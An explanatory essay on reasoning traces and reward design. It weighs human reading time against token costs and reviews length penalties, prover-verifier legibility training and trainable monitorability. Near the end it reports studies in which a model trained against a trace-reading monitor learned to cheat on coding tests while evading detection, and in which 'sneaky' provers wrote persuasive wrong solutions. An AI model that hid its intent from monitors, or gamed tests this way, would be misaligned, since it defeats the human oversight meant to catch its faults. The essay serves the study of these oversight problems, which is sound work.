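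Skimming may do little harm with short answers, since raters who agreed with each other had covered about as much of the text as raters who disagreed. But if a rater gives up after three minutes, an 18-minute trace and a three-hour trace take the same amount of the rater's time, so the rater's choice can't reflect the difference in length. This point about traces is an inference, because de Langis and colleagues studied answers and left out the longest tenth of their examples.

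Pay affects how much raters read. Participants in this experiment got $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, which contained about 14 minutes of reading. Ten pairs of 5,700-token traces would contain six hours of reading, so the same fee would come to 50 cents an hour. A developer would have to offer more, but any fixed fee per pair lets raters earn more per hour by skimming. Paying by the hour removes that incentive, but it also removes much of the rater's reason to object to a long trace, because the developer is paying for the time.

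Developers sometimes measure this time but leave it out of the reward. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to compare two long answers. The researchers treated this time as part of the effort of collecting data. The comparison records which answer won, not how long the choice took.

*ResponseRank* (2025) does use response times in training, to estimate how strongly a rater preferred one answer. Longer texts normally take longer to read, which would distort that estimate, so the researchers compared times only between texts of similar length. They also note that raters may skim longer texts, in which case response times would understate the time a careful reader would need.

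The rater is often a model. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward on 66,000 pairs that DeepSeek-V3 had judged four times each. A model can read two 5,700-token traces for about 11 cents at the illustrative price, and doing so takes up none of a person's working day. A developer could instruct the model to consider a human reader's time, but rating the traces won't show it how long a person would take to read them.

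### When length looks like quality

Someone who can't judge an argument may take its length as a sign of care. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 179 people read models' explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers varied how long the explanations were and how confident they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

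The explanations came from old models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) and weren't reasoning traces. But if raters respond to traces the same way, they will give a longer trace a higher score for a quality it doesn't have.

Preference data have favoured longer answers for years. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how often the longer answer was preferred in three datasets, then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on rewards learned from each.

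| Data | Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred | Average answer before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, general questions | Human raters | 55.7% | 100 and 230 tokens |
| Stack Exchange, technical questions | Users' votes | 59.6% | 203 and 257 tokens |
| RLCD, conversations | Automatic labels | 63.1% | 59 and 94 tokens |

The preference for longer answers was slight, at 55.7%, but training magnified it. The WebGPT reward model's scores had a 0.72 correlation with answer length, and training on them more than doubled that length. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the improvement in reward remained.

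Preference rewards leave out the reader's time partly because the reward models couldn't predict most of the choices with any confidence. They learned most from a minority of easy examples, in which the longer answer had usually won.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on length, with the highest score at a chosen target. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for training with the real reward model. The winners were chosen by AI models simulating human raters, which may have favoured length too. Even so, the result suggests that this training largely taught the model to write more. With data like these, the reward leaves out the reader's time and also gives higher scores to answers that take longer to read.

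Length bias persists, but it has become less uniform. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) describes a systematic push towards length, in which reward models and AI judges favour longer answers and leaderboards have to correct for it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most at or near the state of the art, and found a length bias in every one, though not always in the same direction.

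For each school maths problem in the test, five reward models scored a wrong solution and two correct ones, averaging about 171 and 477 words. A reward model unaffected by length would score each correct solution above the wrong one equally often. The oldest model favoured wordy solutions. Several newer ones penalized them, and could rank a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

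A penalty of this kind also doesn't account sensibly for the reader's time. The longer solution takes about 77 seconds more to read, and hardly anyone would accept a wrong answer to save that much time.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training a small Llama model with one of these newer reward models. The model's answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and got fewer trivia questions right. Neither problem occurred without the penalty. They also reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases, and none reported the evidence needed to rule out this kind of side effect.

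These measurements of length bias all concern answers. There is less evidence on traces, but Roytburg and colleagues found that, among traces with correct answers, reward models' scores had almost no correlation with how much a trace helped smaller models.

### One choice can't separate quality from effort

Better outputs are often longer, which makes it hard to tell how raters judge length itself. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared outputs designed to differ in quality, such as an excellent one and a good one. They chose the better output more often than chance, and about 66% of that advantage was associated with length. This isn't evidence of bias, because the better outputs also tended to be longer and people may have valued the extra content.

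A simple formula shows the difficulty. Suppose that a rater does read both traces, and scores each one by its quality q minus the annoyance of reading it, where t is the reading time in minutes and c is how much the rater minds each minute:

difference in score = (q1 − q2) − c × (t1 − t2)

If the first trace is three points better but takes ten minutes longer to read, and c is 0.3 points per minute, the net difference is zero, so the rater is as likely to choose one trace as the other. A developer could estimate c from enough choices if quality and length varied independently. When they rise together, as in JudgmentBench, the benefit of better content can mask a rater's dislike of long reading. Even a perfect estimate would give only the rater's c, and a busy auditor's might be much higher.

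A comparison can't reveal a cost that both options share, either. Suppose that every trace the model writes for a hard physics problem takes at least half an hour to read. Call the annoyance of that half hour k:

(r1 − k) − (r2 − k) = r1 − r2

Because k cancels out, raters can report which trace is better, but not that both are too long. In the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons determine the reward only up to an added amount that depends on the prompt, a known property that Lamparth and colleagues also discuss. Applying that property to reading time is an argument from the formula, not an experimental result.

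### The people who pay for the reading

The cost of a trace also depends on who ends up reading it:

expected cost = number of readers × chance that each reads it × reading time × value of their time

For a 5,700-token trace, with everyone's time worth $60 an hour and some invented chances of reading it in full:

| Reader | Chance of reading it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| A user who rarely opens traces | 1 in 1,000 | 2 cents |
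| A developer fixing an agent | 1 in 20 | 90 cents |
| A reviewer who has received an alert | Certain | $18 |
| Three auditors investigating an incident | Certain | $54 |

The trace is the same in every row, but the cost of reading it varies by a factor of 3,000. A reward model gives a trace one score during training, before anyone knows which of these people will need to read traces like it. Even if the developer recorded the rater's reading time exactly, it wouldn't determine the cost for these readers.

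Most of these readers are outside the training process. The developer chooses the reward and pays for the computing and the raters, but not for the 18 minutes a user spends looking for an error. Making the trace quicker to read therefore saves the user time but doesn't save the developer money. Economists call this an externality, a burden that falls on someone other than the person whose decision causes it. The developer may still care, since customers may leave if traces waste their time, but the reward doesn't account for that.

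A developer has more reason to count the reading time of its own safety reviewers, because it pays their salaries and could save money. A reward that counted only their time would still leave out the time of users and outside auditors.

### If nobody reads the trace

One objection is that an unread trace takes up no one's time. This is true, and most traces probably do go unread. For closed models, the readers are the company's staff and anyone else it gives access.

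But reading can cost more than the tokens even if few users read the trace. In the example with 600 and 5,700 tokens, the extra reading costs $16.07 and the extra tokens cost about 5 cents, so reading is the larger expected cost if more than about one user in 315 reads the trace in full. At $50 per million tokens, the threshold is about one in 63.

A user may also skip a trace because it is too long. The user then saves 18 minutes but accepts an answer that nobody has checked, so any mistakes in it go undetected. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues support part of this argument, but they don't show how many more people would read a shorter trace.

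### Don't token prices already discourage length?

Customers who pay by the token have only a weak reason to prefer short traces. The extra 5,100 tokens cost five cents, but reading them takes $16 worth of someone's time. The electricity costs even less than the tokens. *Beyond Truncation* measured about 1.9 joules per token for Mistral-7B, a small model. At that rate, 5,100 tokens use enough energy to run a 10-watt light bulb for 16 minutes, about as long as they take to read.

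Even research on wordiness often measures it in tokens. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) measures how much longer a model's answer is than the shortest one that would do, and converts the excess into money at the price per token. A similar calculation would put the cost of the 5,100 extra tokens of reasoning at five cents, without counting the time spent reading them.

The seller can also have an incentive to make traces longer. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) notes that under per-token pricing, a provider's revenue rises in proportion to the tokens it reports. The 5,700-token trace brings in 9.5 times as much as the 600-token one. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested five ways a dishonest provider could secretly lengthen a model's output. All five raised the bill substantially, while the output stayed about as useful. The experiments show that such cheating is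 possible, but they don't show that any company does it.

Honest providers have reasons to cut tokens too. They compete on price, their computing capacity is limited, and each extra token a flat-rate subscriber uses costs them money. These pressures may help explain why GPT-6 Astra uses so much less text than its predecessor, but they haven't reliably kept outputs short. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites 2025 figures from Epoch AI showing that average output on benchmark questions was growing about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models.

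### Can't users choose a terser product?

Users can judge the length of an answer and switch to a more concise model. They can also compare token counts, which firms such as Artificial Analysis publish, or choose a lower effort setting. These options may be enough for someone who reads only the answer.

It works less well for traces. A lower effort setting gives the user less to read but also sacrifices some accuracy. Buyers of closed models can't compare how easy the raw traces are to check. A low token count may also mean that evidence is missing, as OpenAI found with Astra.

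Buyers might not choose the product that is easiest to check, even if they could see everything. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, the formats people liked best weren't the ones that best helped them find errors. Applying that result to the choice of an AI model is an inference.

The reader often isn't the buyer. A company chooses an agent because it finishes the work well and cheaply. If the agent then sends a message to the wrong person, an auditor has to read the transcript of a product somebody else chose, perhaps months earlier. The auditor can't switch to a terser model, because the transcript already exists.

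## How could a reward count the reader's time?

Developers can already train models to write shorter traces, and some methods cut more than 40% of the tokens without losing accuracy. These methods are mainly meant to save computation, so they penalize length equally whether nobody opens the trace or an auditor has to read all of it. A reward could instead penalize reading time multiplied by the chance that someone reads the trace. But that penalty alone would favor an empty trace, so the reward would also have to count how well people can check the model's work.

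### Charging for length

The simplest length penalty is

R = correctness − λ × length

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, length is in tokens, and λ is the charge per token. If λ is 0.0001, a right answer after 2,000 tokens earns 0.8 and one after 6,000 earns 0.4. If λ is 0.001, a right answer after 2,000 tokens earns −1. An immediate wrong answer earns about 0, so the model would do better by giving up.

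*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) avoids this problem by multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks with length. A wrong answer then gets no reward, however short it is.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) argues that developers need to penalize length in some way. It proves that a reward based only on the outcome makes endless reasoning the best strategy. Real training is less extreme, since the thoughts in *Thinking LLMs* got shorter even though the reward ignored length.

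Two early penalties, both from 2025, show how much the details matter. Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, had their model write several answers to each problem and compared the lengths:

length score = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A right answer receives this score on top of its usual reward, while a wrong answer receives it only when the score is negative. If the answers run from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, a right answer gains 0.5 at 1,000 tokens, gains nothing at 3,000, and loses 0.5 at 5,000.

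The short-reasoning version of the model scored 60.8% on the 2024 AIME using an average of 3,272 tokens, about ten minutes of reading. The long-reasoning version scored 77.5%, but it seems to come from a different training run, so the gap doesn't measure how much the penalty lowered the score.

The Kimi team had readers partly in mind, because they wrote that overthinking is "often not preferred by humans". But their formula doesn't penalize each extra minute of reading by a fixed amount. In the example, traces that differ by nearly 13 minutes of reading get rewards one point apart. If the traces ran from 5,000 to 5,100 tokens, a difference of 19 seconds would have the same effect.

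Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user request a length, with an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens". During training, the model lost reward for missing the target:

R = correctness − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

A right answer loses 0.3 in reward if it is 1,000 tokens longer or shorter than requested. A model that solves the problem early therefore earns more by padding its trace, which is the opposite of what a reader wants. A second version, L1-Max, treats the requested length as a maximum and gives right answers more reward for finishing well below it.

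Aggarwal and Welleck tested both versions on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. L1-Max matched the same model without length control, while the exact-length version scored about 1% lower. The exact-length version missed the requested length by about 3% on maths problems and by 20% to 40% on other subjects. Words associated with self-correction and verification appeared about half as often in 512-token outputs as in 4,096-token ones, so the shorter traces may have lost some useful checks as well as repetition.

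The Korean company NAVER used both L1 penalties to train a commercial model, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025). The limits ranged from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, or about 3 to 52 minutes of reading. A developer could let users set such a limit as a reading time, with ten minutes equal to about 3,200 tokens.

### How much can training cut?

Penalising a model for every token can make it much less accurate. In an experiment in *Beyond Token Length* (2025), a model trained with a per-token penalty got 64.2% on a set of maths problems, compared with 92.0% for one trained with a per-paragraph penalty. Its outputs averaged 598 tokens instead of 1,353, which would save the reader two and a half minutes per output. The penalty may have been too high, since at 0.001 per token, a thousand tokens would cancel out a one-point reward for a right answer.

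*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that accuracy losses like this come from poor training methods, not from the simplicity of the penalty. The NVIDIA team used about the simplest penalty there is, cutting off any output that exceeds a limit. After improving other parts of the training, they reduced output length by over 70% and still beat the accuracy of earlier methods.

ByteDance's SAGE-RL, from February 2026, changes which traces the model learns from without adding a penalty. The researchers found that a model often assigns a high probability to stopping once it has the answer, but ordinary sampling makes it continue. For each training problem, they generated six answers by ordinary sampling and two with a procedure that stops when the model signals that it has finished. According to The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution*, models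 trained this way used 44.1% fewer tokens on average and scored 2.1% higher. Qwen3-8B's average output fell from 18,342 tokens to 9,183 with no loss of accuracy, which would cut the reading time from 58 minutes to 29. The SAGE-RL paper, *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026), reports that the trained models more often stopped as soon as they had the right answer.

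Other methods try to identify which steps are worth keeping. In *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model mark which earlier steps each later step depended on. Their method, RECAP, starts at the final answer and passes credit back along those links, so unused steps get very little. It also measures whether each step made the right answer more likely. On one 7-billion-parameter model, RECAP cut tokens by 8% to 31% and raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points. Most of the reduction in tokens came from fewer dead ends and unnecessary steps rather than terser wording, so readers should benefit from nearly all of it.

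In *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026) tried a gentler adjustment called PCRS. It reduces an existing length penalty by up to 10% on passages that set up the reasoning and raises it by 10% on repeated sentences.

| Method | What changes in training | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLER | Cuts off long outputs | Over 70% fewer | Higher than earlier methods |
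| SAGE-RL | Adds examples that stop on time | 44% fewer | 2.1% higher |
| RECAP | Gives more credit to steps that later steps use | 8–31% fewer | 2.0–3.7 points higher |
| PCRS | Varies the penalty by type of step | 3% fewer than an ordinary penalty | Same |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models and baselines. PCRS started from traces that a penalty had already shortened, and cut a further 43 seconds from a 23-minute read.

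Researchers tested these methods mostly on small models and math problems, and judged them by token count and accuracy. The results don't show whether a person could check the shorter traces any faster.

### What the penalties count

The basic penalties treat every token alike. Newer ones vary the penalty by how much a step helps the model. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, penalizes only length beyond that of the median correct answer and puts most of the penalty on unimportant steps. Neither kind of penalty depends on how many people will read the trace.

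The mismatch is clearest with agents. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a coding agent that can write a certain number of tokens, N, for free. A successful run of n tokens, where n is larger than N, earns

R = 1 − α × ln(n / N)

Under this formula, each doubling of length lowers the reward by the same amount. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens adds half an hour of reading and going from one million to two million adds 52 hours, but the penalty grows equally. The count also leaves out tool results, which can make up much of what an auditor has to read.

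### A charge for expected reading

The reward could include a penalty for the expected cost of reading the trace, which is the chance q that someone reads it in full, multiplied by the reading time in hours and the value of an hour of the reader's time.

At 238 words a minute and $60 an hour, reading costs about $0.00315 per token. Adding the price of the token and dividing by what a right answer is worth gives the λ in the simple penalty:

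λ = (token price + q × $0.00315) / value of a right answer

Suppose tokens cost $10 per million and a right answer is worth $50. For a 5,700-token trace:

| Chance that someone reads it | Expected cost of tokens and reading | Share of the reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.06 | 0.11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.07 | 0.15% |
| 1 in 300 | $0.12 | 0.23% |
| 1 in 20 | $0.96 | 1.9% |
| Certain | $18.02 | 36% |

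As before, reading costs more than the tokens once people read more than about one trace in 300. If the only reader is a reviewer who opens one trace in 1,000, the reader's time adds less than a third to the charge, and a penalty designed to save computing is nearly enough. If a developer reads one trace in 20, the charge should be about 17 times the cost of the tokens alone.

The formula can also be applied to an existing penalty, L1's 0.0003. If it were a simple charge for each token, it would suit a right answer worth about 3 cents if nobody reads the trace, or about $10.50 if somebody always does.

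A developer has to set q before anyone has read the trace. Records of how often people open traces for each type of task would give a starting point, but using them directly could make the reward favour long traces, because people skip those. Suppose one user in ten reads a 600-token trace and one in 1,000 reads a 5,700-token trace. The expected reading cost is then 19 cents for the short trace and 2 cents for the long one, so the long one would get the better reward. It would be better to estimate the share of people who would read a trace of reasonable length, and use that share for traces of every length.

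Token counts also don't measure the effect of dense wording on reading time. The developer could replace them with predicted reading times, like those Cekini and colleagues calculated from eye movements. Even then, the penalty treats reading only as a drawback. A model that can get the right answer without writing down its reasoning gets the highest reward by doing so, which leaves the checker with no evidence.

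### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for solutions that a much weaker model could check. They hoped people would find those solutions easier to check too.

The researchers, then at OpenAI, first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on primary-school maths problems and rewarded only correct answers. The model began solving each problem in several ways, so its solutions got longer. Later in training, many of them became largely unintelligible even though the answers were still right. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, enough time to read about 180 words. Their judgements became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

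Kirchner and colleagues then set up a game between two models. The large model, called the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, called the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. Each round has two stages:

1. The researchers train the verifier on a mix of right and wrong solutions.
2. They train the prover in two roles. In its "helpful" role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

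The next verifier then trains on the sneaky solutions and has to learn to catch subtler mistakes. The helpful prover can't rely on a confident style to get a high score from this verifier, because the sneaky prover can copy it.

Over several rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as they had been before training, and it solved substantially more problems. It still solved fewer than the model rewarded only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

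The game worked when the verifier's training compute was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's. When it was only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow, so a developer can't simply use the best available model as the verifier.

The researchers also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, without assigning it a role. In a pilot study that had design flaws, this made no significant difference to how accurately people judged its solutions. In the same pilot, people seemed to find the sneaky prover's mistakes harder to spot in later rounds.

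This is direct evidence that training can make a model's reasoning quicker for people to check. However, the problems were easy and had known answers, and the solutions were short enough to judge in under a minute. The reward also didn't include the contractors' time, which fell as a side effect of making solutions easier for the verifier to check. The same might not happen with an agent's transcript.

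### Rewarding traces that reveal what the model will do

A safety reviewer needs a trace that reveals what the model is about to do, including things nobody thought to look for. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) rewards traces for revealing this, without specifying any particular kind of misconduct.

For each prompt, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output. The method then asks how much more likely an output is after its own trace than after a typical trace for the same prompt:

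score = log P(output after its own trace) − log(average P(output after each trace))

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average is 0.3, so the score is log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If the trace said only "Let me think carefully", the output might be equally likely after all four, and the score would be zero. (The full method also divides by the length of the output.)

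Training focuses on the least informative traces. A second term in the objective discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given trace. Without that term, the model could raise its score by inventing a private code.

Anwar and colleagues tested whether this could undo the damage from a length penalty. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, and its monitorability score on graduate-level science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The score combines Emmons and colleagues' ratings for legibility and coverage. Their method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the token savings. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings.

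When Anwar and colleagues started from uncompressed models, the traces got longer. With the looser of two settings, the average trace on the science questions grew from 71 sentences to 115. On a set of ethical questions, another model's traces roughly doubled in length. An automated monitor can easily handle the extra text, but a person would need 60% to 100% more time to read it all.

Another limitation is that a trace can predict the output without explaining it. "I'll answer 15" makes the answer 15 very likely, but contains no reasoning to check. The higher scores suggest that the models added more than such announcements. But an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, assigned those scores, and the study had no human readers.

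### Measuring the checking itself

A more direct approach is to have people check traces and base the reward on how they do. For a trace whose correctness is already known, the score could be

score = share of correct verdicts × value of a correct verdict − average minutes × wage

Suppose people judge one trace correctly 90% of the time in 4 minutes, and another 95% of the time in 12 minutes. A reward could multiply the value of a correct verdict by the chance of reaching one, then subtract $1 for each minute of reading. If a correct verdict is worth $20, the first trace scores $14 and the second $7. If it is worth $500, the first scores $446 and the second $463. Measuring only accuracy or only time would miss this trade-off, and the right balance depends on how serious a mistake would be.

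The score has to cover wrong solutions as well as correct ones. Otherwise, the quickest way to a high score would be to get readers to accept every answer, and Palod and colleagues found that readers of raw traces already accepted just over half of the wrong ones. The score also has to include how accurately readers judge the answers, because a reward for speed alone would favour any trace that persuades people quickly.

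Human time is the main obstacle. The training set for PCRS had 10,112 problems, and the model wrote four responses to each. If someone spent ten minutes on every response, reading them all once would take about 6,700 hours, or more than three working years. A developer would more likely collect scores for a smaller sample and train a second model to predict the rest. A sample of a thousand traces would take 167 hours and cost about $10,000 at $60 an hour. The model being rewarded might then learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, so people would have to keep testing new traces.

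Kirchner and colleagues measured both quantities this reward requires, so collecting them is feasible. They used the measurements to evaluate the training, not to guide it. They also tested their method on human readers, unlike the experiments on length penalties and on trainable monitorability described here.

### Does training the trace make it a worse record?

OpenAI doesn't train its models' reasoning traces directly, partly because a model could learn to hide its intent. A reward for short or clear traces could cause a similar problem. If training can change what the model writes more easily than how it reasons, the trace becomes easier to read but less faithful to the model's reasoning.

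A reward is most dangerous when it penalizes the model for what its trace reveals. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to pass coding tests while avoiding detection by a monitor that read its trace. After training, the model cheated on 86% of the problems, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating.

Length penalties discourage sentences that don't help the model get the answer, regardless of what those sentences disclose. An example is "I can't find the hall's electricity price, so I'll guess 30 cents." The calculation needs the 30 cents but not the admission that it is a guess. A method such as RECAP might give the admission very little credit, because no later step depends on it. This is an inference, but it fits the drop in monitorability that Anwar and colleagues measured after training for shorter traces.

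Rewards for the answer alone also change traces, so a trace that nobody has trained directly isn't a neutral record either. Defenders of training the trace use this as one of their arguments, but it doesn't show that training the trace directly is harmless.

Anwar and colleagues also reply that their method uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. When they applied it to the cheating model, the monitor caught 37% of the remaining cheating, and the model cheated on only 27% of the problems. After allowing for length, they found no meaningful increase in the model's ability to control what its traces looked like. But they acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee there will be no such increase, and that they tested models with deliberately created faults. A stronger model might find ways around the method that these models didn't.

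The objection matters more to a safety reviewer than to someone checking a proof, because tidying up a trace may remove evidence of why the model behaved as it did.

### Charging only for an explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggest a way to avoid most of this conflict. One model would be rewarded only for accuracy and could reason in any form. A second model would turn the first model's trace into an explanation for people, and only the second model's reward would depend on how easy the explanation is to check. They expect this to reduce the legibility tax too, since the first model would no longer have to solve the problem and present the solution clearly in the same text.

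The penalty for reading time would then apply to the explanation. If a 5,700-token trace becomes a 600-token explanation, the reader saves 16 minutes, and the full trace remains available to auditors and automated monitors. The second model, which writes the explanation, should earn reward when readers correctly judge whether the answer is right, so a good explanation of a wrong answer would make the mistake easy to find.

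Using two separate models matters because training one part of a model's output can affect the rest. Anwar and colleagues cite research in which training only on outputs led models to hide things in their traces. If the same model wrote both the trace and the explanation, rewarding reassuring explanations might also make the traces more reassuring.

Kirchner and colleagues proposed this arrangement as future work and didn't test it. It would suit a user who wants to check an answer. It would help a safety reviewer much less, because the explanation might leave out the passage that matters. The reviewer would still have to find that passage in the trace, which the reward wouldn't have shortened.
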